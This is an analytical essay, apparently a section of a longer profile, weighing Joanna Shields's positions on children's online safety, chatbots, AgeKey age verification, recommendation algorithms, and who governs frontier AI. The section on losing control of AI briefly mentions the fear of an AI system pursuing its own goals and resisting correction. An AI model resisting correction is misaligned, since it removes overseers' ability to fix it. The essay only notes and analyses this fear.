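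AI-generated CSAM was already illegal in the UK before 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 also made it an offence to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to produce it, as PoliticsHome's *Children must not be collateral damage in the race to AI* (2026) explains. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026). While the bill was before Parliament, ministers proposed amendments to help developers and child safety bodies test whether AI models could produce such material. Testers need legal protection because making an illegal image is a crime even in a safety test.

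The new offence does not cover a chatbot that encourages a child to depend on it. In the April 2026 debate (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026), a supporter of Baroness Kidron's rival amendment complained that the government was dealing only with illegal content and had left out designs that "mimic human relationships". The government instead offered a power to change the Online Safety Act later and a progress report by December 2026.

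### Chatbots, algorithms and mental health

Many children use chatbots for company or advice. *Me Myself AI Report* (2025), by the British online safety organisation Internet Matters, found that 15% of children who had used chatbots would rather talk to one than to a real person. Among vulnerable children, 16% said they used chatbots because they wanted a friend. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), the newest edition of the survey Shields cited, found that 67% of American minors had used a chatbot or AI companion. Of those users, 31% had asked for help with something scary or confusing that had happened to them, and 11% had engaged in flirtatious, romantic or sexual conversations.

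These surveys show that children form attachments to chatbots, but not how often the attachments do harm. A child who tells a chatbot about abuse may get bad advice, or may be taking a first step towards telling an adult. Setzer's death is a single case, so it shows that the worst outcome is possible but not how common it is. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found documented emotional harms in adults and minors, but called the scientific evidence on minors limited. Shields's worry is reasonable, though she states it with more certainty than the research supports.

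Social media has been studied much more, but researchers disagree about its effects. In the keynote, Shields relied on Jonathan Haidt's 2024 book *The Anxious Generation*, which blames smartphones and social media for a rise in anxiety and depression among teenagers. The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing the book in *Nature* that year, wrote that researchers had looked for large effects and found mostly small or mixed associations. She added that unhappiness may lead teenagers to use social media more, rather than the reverse.

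Thorn's latest survey has the same difficulty. Among children who had used a platform before they were old enough, 41% reported an online sexual interaction, compared with 13% of those who had not. Thorn acknowledges that early access may expose children to risk, or children who already face more risk may be more inclined to break the age rules.

Some of Shields's claims do not depend on Haidt being right. An algorithm can push self-harm videos at a vulnerable 13-year-old even if social media has little effect on the average child. That is a good reason to regulate what algorithms recommend to children. A ban on social media for everyone under 16 needs stronger evidence, because it also affects the many children who come to no harm.

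The British government has decided to act before researchers agree. In December 2025 a minister told peers that the government was still assessing the evidence (Parallel Parliament, *Children*, 2025). By September 2026 it was planning age-based access, curfews and limits on features from March 2027 (McConvey, *UK social media restrictions to take effect March 2027*, 2026).

### The incentive argument

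In the November 2025 essay, Shields explained why she thinks companies have failed to protect children. Many people inside them understand the risks, she wrote, but "incentives overpower ethics". Her argument has five steps:

1. Companies earn more when people spend more time on their products.
2. Children "generate the highest engagement".
3. Protecting children therefore costs a company growth, so voluntary action cannot be the foundation of child protection.
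4. Law is essential but cannot be the main mechanism, because technology changes faster than legislation and products spread across the world faster than enforcement.
5. Companies therefore have to change from within, so that protecting children also makes commercial sense.

The link between time spent and revenue is clear for services that depend on advertising. It is weaker for a chatbot with a fixed monthly fee. A subscriber who talks for longer costs the company more to serve, although one who feels attached is less likely to cancel. Shields gives no evidence that children are the most engaged users. Thorn found that 80% of the minors in its survey used YouTube every day and 60% used TikTok, but it did not survey adults. Her argument would still work if she claimed only that children's attention is valuable enough for companies to want to keep it.

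In June 2026 the UK government gave industry three months to act on child safety and said it would legislate if they did not, according to Westminster Brief's *Digital Safety* (2026). *Device-level child safety controls to be legislated in UK as deadline expires* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the deadline passed in September and ministers announced a law requiring safety controls on devices. Even the threat of legislation did not produce enough voluntary action to satisfy the government. This supports Shields's doubts about voluntary action, but it is a bad sign for her hope that companies will change from within.

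The last step in her argument is the weakest. If incentives overpower ethics, companies will not change their incentives out of conscience, so something outside them has to force the change. Parents, advertisers and the fear of lawsuits can apply some pressure, though lawsuits also depend on law. Shields wants independent auditors to have "real access" to companies' data, but a company with something to hide would probably refuse unless a law required it.

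*AgeKey and the Potential Emergence of American-Style Age Verification* (Jones and Morell, 2026) describes a useful precedent. In 2009 researchers proposed Do Not Track, a browser setting that told websites a user did not want to be tracked. The standard was well designed and the major browsers adopted it, but it failed because very few websites obeyed it. No law required them to, and tracking was profitable.

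Her argument is stronger if law is seen as a way to change incentives rather than an alternative to changing them. A law need not anticipate every new product if it makes companies pay when their products harm children. Shields came close to saying this in the keynote, when she asked for penalties that companies could not dismiss as "a cost of doing business". But in the same speech she told companies they need not wait for regulation, and the 2025 essay does not explain what would make them act without it.

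### Age assurance and AgeKey

Shields calls age assurance that protects privacy "a necessary baseline", because a platform cannot give children extra protection unless it knows which users are children. She is promoting a particular version of it through the OpenAge Initiative. The company k-ID launched the initiative in November 2025, the month of her essay, and announced her as chair of the initiative's advisory board. Its main product is AgeKey, a reusable credential that records the result of an age check without recording the user's identity.

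Users first prove their age with a selfie that software uses to estimate age, an identity document, a bank's confirmation or a similar method. They can then save the result as an AgeKey, which relies on passkeys, the technology that lets people log in to websites with a fingerprint or screen lock instead of a password. The device creates a private cryptographic key, which stays on the device or in the user's password manager, and a linked public key. The public key goes to OpenAge's servers with the user's age range and the method, provider and time of the original check, according to Biometric Update's *With OpenAge, k-ID presents itself as one big interoperable solution*.

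When the user visits another site, that site checks whether they are above a certain age. The user unlocks the AgeKey the way they would unlock a phone, and the site receives a yes or no. The site can accept only certain kinds of check, such as recent ones or ones that used an identity document.

AgeKey's supporters call this "double-blind". The Age Verification Providers Association's *OpenAge Initiative* explains that the site cannot see who did the original check or recognise a returning user, while the company that did the check cannot see where the user goes afterwards. This improves on uploading a passport to every site. There is a small gap, because a site that accepts checks from only one provider will know which provider a successful user went to. Every reuse also passes through k-ID's system, so users must trust that k-ID has built it as described.

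k-ID (2025) said that people had used AgeKeys about 5 million times before the launch. The advisory board includes the heads of the Family Online Safety Institute, whose members include Google and Microsoft, and of the British online safety charity SWGfL. Meta, Discord and Snap are among the platforms that reportedly plan to adopt AgeKey, but Jones and Morell noted in January 2026 that Roblox and TikTok had not publicly joined.

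k-ID is a private company that sells age checks and compliance software, with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It charges sites a fraction of a cent each time someone reuses an AgeKey, so it stands to gain if governments require the checks that Shields recommends. Her support for age verification goes back to 2015, long before k-ID existed, so the company did not give her the idea. But readers of her essay should know about the connection, and the essay does not mention it.

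### Objections to age checks

Privacy campaigners object that adults will have to identify themselves to use ordinary websites. Open Rights Group's *Say No to ID for online access* (2026) warns that age-check companies may lose users' documents and face scans in data breaches or use them for profiling. Corby (2026), who represents the Age Verification Providers Association, replies that providers can keep the data on the user's device and that independent auditors can certify their systems. AgeKey also reduces how often people have to hand over documents, but it does not remove the first check, when users reveal the most.

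Some people may be unable to prove their age. Computer Weekly's *Age verification tech could put children at greater risk, says think tank* (2026) reports a warning from the Foundation for Information Policy Research that compulsory checks could shut vulnerable groups out of online services. In response, the industry offers several methods, including face scans for people without documents. Corby says these scans correctly judge 99.3% of 13- to 17-year-olds to be under 21. But a site that sets the cut-off at 21 to keep out under-18s will also turn away many 18- to 20-year-olds, who then need another form of proof. The figure also doesn't measure how well a scan can tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, which a social media limit of 16 requires.

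Children also get around age limits. In Thorn's latest survey, 47% of minors had used a service before they were old enough. Of those, 63% had lied about their age, for instance by giving a false birthday, and proper age assurance would stop much of that. But 19% had got someone older to help them make an account and 16% had used a shared account, and both are harder to prevent. AgeKey has a similar weakness, because a child who knows the passcode to a parent's tablet may be able to use the parent's AgeKey.

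Users can also get around age checks with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in a different country. Corby argues that sites can often detect this from clues such as a device's time zone. Open Rights Group cites research from Australia, which has banned under-16s from social media, as evidence that age limits do not keep children off the platforms. Corby replies that Australia is introducing its checks in phases, which delays their effect.

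Even a perfect age check would not change the recommendation algorithm. A platform would know which users are children, but it would still earn money from their attention, and without a legal duty it could ignore their ages. This is why Jones and Morell, who support age verification, want laws that require sites to use it.

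## What does she think the wider risks of AI are, and who should govern it?

Shields thinks AI threatens democracy as well as children. She argues that social media algorithms have divided people, that a handful of companies control the most capable AI models, and that most countries have no say in how those models develop. She wants governments to agree international rules. But she has put much of her recent effort into a voluntary covenant with religious leaders and a foundation set up by Microsoft and an Abu Dhabi company. The foundation is somewhat at odds with her warnings about concentrated power.

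### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France launched the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 with 13 other founding members, including the UK, the United States, India and the European Union. It brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society for research and pilot projects. Shields became co-chair of its steering committee in November 2020 and also chaired the plenary of its experts.

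The partnership defined responsible AI as AI that respects human rights and democratic values. On her website, Joanna Shields writes that AI should be "magnanimous, not malevolent", that people should keep its bias in check, and that it should serve everyone equally. These aims don't specify how much bias is too much or who should decide, and the partnership had no power to compel companies or governments.

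She also calls the lack of regulation one of the most pressing challenges in AI. The partnership's founding members included no African or Arab countries. She later complained about a similar problem, that a few countries discuss rules for a technology everyone will use.

### Social media algorithms and democracy

Shields set out her views on AI and democracy most fully in the Lords on 25 July 2024, in a speech that appears in Parallel Parliament's *King’s Speech* (2026). There were 73 national elections that year, and she said the media had focused on whether AI would produce convincing fake audio and video. She thought recommendation algorithms deserved more attention, because they spread such material to large audiences.

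She blamed the platforms for selling advertising based on their users' data, a business that rewards provocative material. Advertising that once paid for journalism has moved to the same companies. Newspapers have put their reporting behind paywalls while false stories circulate for free, which Shields said had made truth "a luxury good". She did not mention that she had worked on AdSense at Google and run Facebook's business in Europe.

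Her evidence for this part was thin. She cited a Harvard study in which roughly a quarter of young people got their news mainly from YouTube, a quarter from Instagram and slightly fewer from TikTok. These figures don't show whether the news is false, since newspapers and broadcasters also post on those platforms. "Luxury good" is also an exaggeration in Britain, where anyone can read the BBC's news website for free.

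Research supports her claims about what algorithms promote more strongly than her claims about how this affects people. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose with the most recent posts from accounts that users followed. The algorithm favoured emotional posts and posts hostile to political opponents. Users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose.

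But removing the algorithm does not seem to make people less polarised, at least not quickly. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. They also saw more content from untrustworthy sources than users who kept the algorithm. This result counts against Shields's claim to peers that algorithms amplify misinformation "exponentially" while accurate posts get "minimal exposure".

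Three months may be too short to undo years of influence. Facebook had also temporarily changed its usual algorithm around the election, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. A later experiment did find an effect. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to rearrange people's feeds on X for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. People who saw fewer posts hostile to opponents or to democracy felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, while those who saw more felt colder by a similar amount.

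So algorithms can probably make political hostility somewhat worse, but the evidence does not show that they are its main cause, or that they are "programming our thoughts and feelings", as Shields claims. She also warns that algorithms create the conditions for violence and civil unrest. That is a guess about the long run, which experiments lasting days or months can't test.

She also said that summits and safety institutes were concentrating on future systems while the AI that had driven the digital economy for a decade remained "largely unregulated". That was a reasonable complaint about British policy but less fair to the EU, whose Digital Services Act already required the largest platforms to explain their recommendation systems and offer a version that does not rely on profiling users. Shields asked for much the same rules, to ensure "transparency and choice", without mentioning the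 Act. Such rules would leave the advertising business in place, although later in the speech she called the companies' business models the underlying cause.

The speech also shows that she had begun to doubt the voluntary approach before her WeProtect keynote that December. She said governments had spent more than a decade seeking voluntary compliance while companies' incentives to cooperate "remain misaligned". Lord Coaker, who replied for the government, mentioned disinformation as a threat and AI as a future military technology. Parallel Parliament's *King's Speech Debate* (2024) records no response from him to her argument about algorithms.

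### Who should control frontier AI

When Shields next spoke in a debate on a King's Speech, on 21 May 2026, her main subject was frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. She complained that the speech, which sets out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, had not mentioned AI. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, notes that the government planned laws on cybersecurity, facial recognition and other digital subjects, but no separate law on AI.

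She told peers that an unelected "handful of individuals" were increasingly deciding the course of AI, and that most countries were "inheriting" the results. She said she knew from personal experience that many of the people building the systems cared about their responsibilities, but that their ability to build AI did not give them democratic legitimacy. Without common rules, a company that held back would lose business to one that did not.

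A US decision soon provided an example of how dependent other countries are. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the Lords, for the government, that the best approach to AI was to keep collaborating with other countries and sharing standards. Lord Markham then asked what Britain was doing about American restrictions on foreigners' access to AI.

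Shields gave the example of a company that had refused to let its systems be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. She said its competitors had accepted "unrestricted use" and won the contract. The company was Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Pentagon over those two uses. Shields was right about the refusal, but "unrestricted" overstates what OpenAI accepted when it announced an agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI agreed to all lawful uses, but said its contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and using its models to direct autonomous weapons. Critics doubted that those limits would hold.

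She left out the strongest evidence that restraint can hurt a company. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's statements. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

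The dispute supports her point about competition but complicates her point about legitimacy, because an elected government punished an unelected company for insisting on limits. The government argued in court that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, and the majority agreed. That argument is close to Shields's objection to private control. Someone who wants democratic governments in charge has to accept that they may choose fewer safeguards than the companies would, or explain what should restrain the governments.

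Shields called for international cooperation on AI. She asked ministers to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, so both could take part in discussions about rules. But Shields called for a coalition of democratic nations, and some G20 members, including China, are not democracies. The G20 also leaves out most of the countries that she said had no part in decisions about AI, although the African Union is a member.

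Ministers gave her little encouragement. Baroness Chapman of Darlington had opened the debate by saying the presidency would promote global growth and stability. Lord Coaker closed it without mentioning Shields or AI, though he promised written replies to everyone who had spoken (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

### Losing control of AI

In her 2024 speech, Shields mentioned "potential existential risks from advanced AI systems" only as something experts had warned about. She said discussion of future systems should continue, then returned to the subject of social media. She came closer to discussing these risks herself in a November 2025 speech at the Vatican about protecting children.

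There she said she had seen frontier AI behave in ways its creators could not fully understand or predict, which she called "both frightening and thrilling". In *Putting Humanity First in the AI Era*, Shields argued that shutting AI down is "neither possible nor plausible", because models evolve faster than any means of containing them. She concluded that people must "look beyond governance to conscience" and that AI builders should hold a sustained dialogue with religious leaders.

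She is right that developers don't fully understand their models. A model gains its abilities through training, without anyone writing out the steps it will follow, and researchers can explain only parts of what happens inside. But companies train each version and decide whether to release it, so models don't evolve by themselves, and a government could stop the companies at several points. Removing every copy of every AI model from the world would be hard, but the American order to Anthropic shows that a government can have particular models withdrawn.

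Her conclusion also doesn't follow very well from her premises. If AI is advancing faster than people can contain it, one response is to contain it better, for example with licences for the most capable models, outside testing or limits on training. Conscience might persuade a developer to accept such measures, but it can't replace them. Six months later Shields seemed to recognise this when she told the Lords that good intentions were not enough.

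The dangers Shields describes usually come from people who use AI to deceive and abuse others or to gather power. In May 2026 she called AI "a present contest over power, incentives and control", no longer a theoretical question of future risk. She also warned that democracies might gradually surrender agency to AI systems, which would be a slow loss of control that people allow to happen. She has not discussed in any detail the separate fear that a capable AI system will pursue its own goals and resist correction. She also does not seem to have said in her own voice that AI could cause human extinction, or to have estimated how likely that is.

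### The Faith-AI Covenant

Shields is now trying to organise the dialogue she called for at the Vatican. The Faith-AI Covenant held its first meeting in New York on 30 April 2026. The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva organisation that works on extremism and human trafficking, runs it with Shields's firm, Precognition. Shields chairs the covenant with Dana Humaid Al Marzouqi, the alliance's chief executive.

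OpenAI and Anthropic sent representatives to the closed-door meeting. *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by CP24, lists Mormon, Greek Orthodox, Baha'i, Sikh and Hindu organisations among the religious participants. Organisers planned more meetings in several countries and a final summit in Abu Dhabi, after which an advisory group would oversee the follow-up work. At the third roundtable, in Nairobi on 13 October, participants discussed radicalisation, young people's wellbeing and how AI represents African languages and values, according to Christian Daily International's *African faith leaders discuss AI safety and ethics at Nairobi roundtable*.

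Shields wants the meetings to produce "norms or principles" that companies will follow. In an essay in the Taipei Times (2026), she and Al Marzouqi argued that AI already influences how people make moral decisions, so it reflects somebody's values whether or not anyone chose them openly. They said that religions have centuries of experience in moral reasoning and that many people trust religious leaders, but they did not claim that religion could make a machine virtuous. They also wanted a verified body of religious knowledge that AI systems could use to avoid misrepresenting a faith.

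The project has obvious difficulties. Rabbi Diana Gerson, who took part in New York, told the Associated Press that religious communities have different priorities. Even members of one religion may disagree on what a verified body of its teaching should contain. The public does not elect religious leaders either, and they do not speak for people without a religion. Involving them therefore does little to answer Shields's complaint about democratic legitimacy, though it does widen the range of people companies hear from.

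Other critics questioned the purpose. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI non-profit Humane Intelligence, said such efforts are at best a distraction and at worst divert attention "from things that really matter". Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected that these conversations assume companies will build the technology. Shields does assume this, since she said at the Vatican that nobody can shut AI down. Brian Boyd of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, was more sympathetic. He thought the companies' interest was partly public relations, but he also saw "an earnest questioning" among some of their staff.

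Boyd's view has some support. Scientific American reports that the head of AI and Faith, which advises technology companies on ethics, remembers Anthropic staff saying of moral questions about AI, "These questions have become too big for us." But a sincere company can still abandon a principle when keeping it becomes expensive. The covenant will have no legal authority, and voluntary promises are useful mainly when someone can check them. *Plans for global roundtables focus on moral boundaries of AI developing covenant* quotes Shields as writing, "Regulation moves in years; frontier AI moves in minutes." But a law can be flexible, which answers both this argument and the similar one she made against Baroness Howe's bill in 2015.

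Shields welcomed Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI in her May speech, but even he has put more weight on institutions. He told scientists in October 2026 that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known and that institutions need to put them into practice, according to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026).

### The Responsible AI Future Foundation

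Shields's other large project is the Responsible AI Future Foundation, where she is executive chair. Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, launched it in February 2025 at the United Arab Emirates (UAE) embassy in Paris. Its research partner is Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi. G42 announced that one of its companies, Inception, would lead the foundation's programme. Neither Microsoft nor G42 seems to have published how much money it gives the foundation.

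Microsoft said in 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, according to The Star's *Microsoft to launch 'responsible AI' foundation in Abu Dhabi* (2025). G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

At the launch, the founders said the foundation would study AI safety and bias and develop tools such as risk assessments, technical audits and external ethics boards. Shields has since described a more ambitious plan to help poorer countries gain sovereign AI, meaning AI infrastructure and models that a country controls. In the first phase, the foundation would train governments and help each country write an "AI constitution", so that the models it used reflected its laws and culture. In the second, it would help them build working systems for health, farming and education, find the electricity to run them, and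 pay for them.

In *Advancing Sovereign AI Across the Global South*, Shields makes a serious case for doing this. The countries concerned have the world's youngest populations, who will otherwise grow up as passive users of systems built elsewhere. Many of their governments have an AI strategy but few working systems, and she thinks a tested set of designs could cut the time needed from years to months. She also wants safeguards in place from the start, because she saw what happened to children when companies built social media without them. This is consistent with what she told the Lords about countries that inherit AI they had no say in.

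The details of her proposal are less consistent with sovereignty. Shields suggests that countries could exchange resources, energy or data for access to AI, or pay for what they use as they do for electricity. She says this would avoid debt and dependency. But a country that pays for AI as it uses it does not control it, and the owner can raise the price or cut off access. A repressive government could also use an AI constitution to build its censorship into the models its citizens rely on.

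She also praises the UAE-US AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which she says is meant to serve half the world's population. Stargate UAE, the data centre there, was to open its first 200 megawatts of capacity in 2026, according to Mohamed bin Zayed's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). G42 is building it with partners including OpenAI. If poorer countries come to depend on it, they will have replaced some of their dependence on American companies with dependence on a site that G42 and American companies run together.

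Shields calls Abu Dhabi a "neutral convenor" outside the traditional power blocs, which both rich and poor countries can trust. An African minister may well find it easier to work with than Washington or Beijing. But the campus was announced under a partnership between the American and Emirati governments, so Abu Dhabi is hardly neutral between the United States and China. The UAE is also a federation of hereditary rulers that does not allow political parties. In the Lords, Shields objected to unelected people controlling AI and asked democratic nations to take the lead. She did not mention the foundation in that speech.

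Her ties to Abu Dhabi go beyond the foundation. WeProtect held its 2024 summit there, the Faith-AI Covenant is due to finish there, and in their essay she and Al Marzouqi named the UAE first among the countries that inspired the covenant. None of this shows that anyone has told her what to say, and some of her criticism of AI companies is severe. But she has not publicly explained why power concentrated in G42 and Microsoft should worry people less than power concentrated elsewhere. A published account of the foundation's funding and a board that its founders could not dismiss would make her case easier to believe.

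There is little sign yet of what the foundation has achieved. In November 2025 it co-hosted the Abu Dhabi Global AI Summit with G42, Microsoft and the consultancy Eurasia Group. Zawya's *AI access and governance take center stage* quotes Shields saying that the summit would turn the foundation's ambition into action. Al Mahmoud (2026), in *Emirates Foundation links up with Responsible AI to harness the tech*, reports an agreement signed in New York the following September, but the "Responsible AI" in the headline may not be Shields's foundation. Shields had promised to help countries get public services working in months, but no government appears to have announced one built with the foundation's help.
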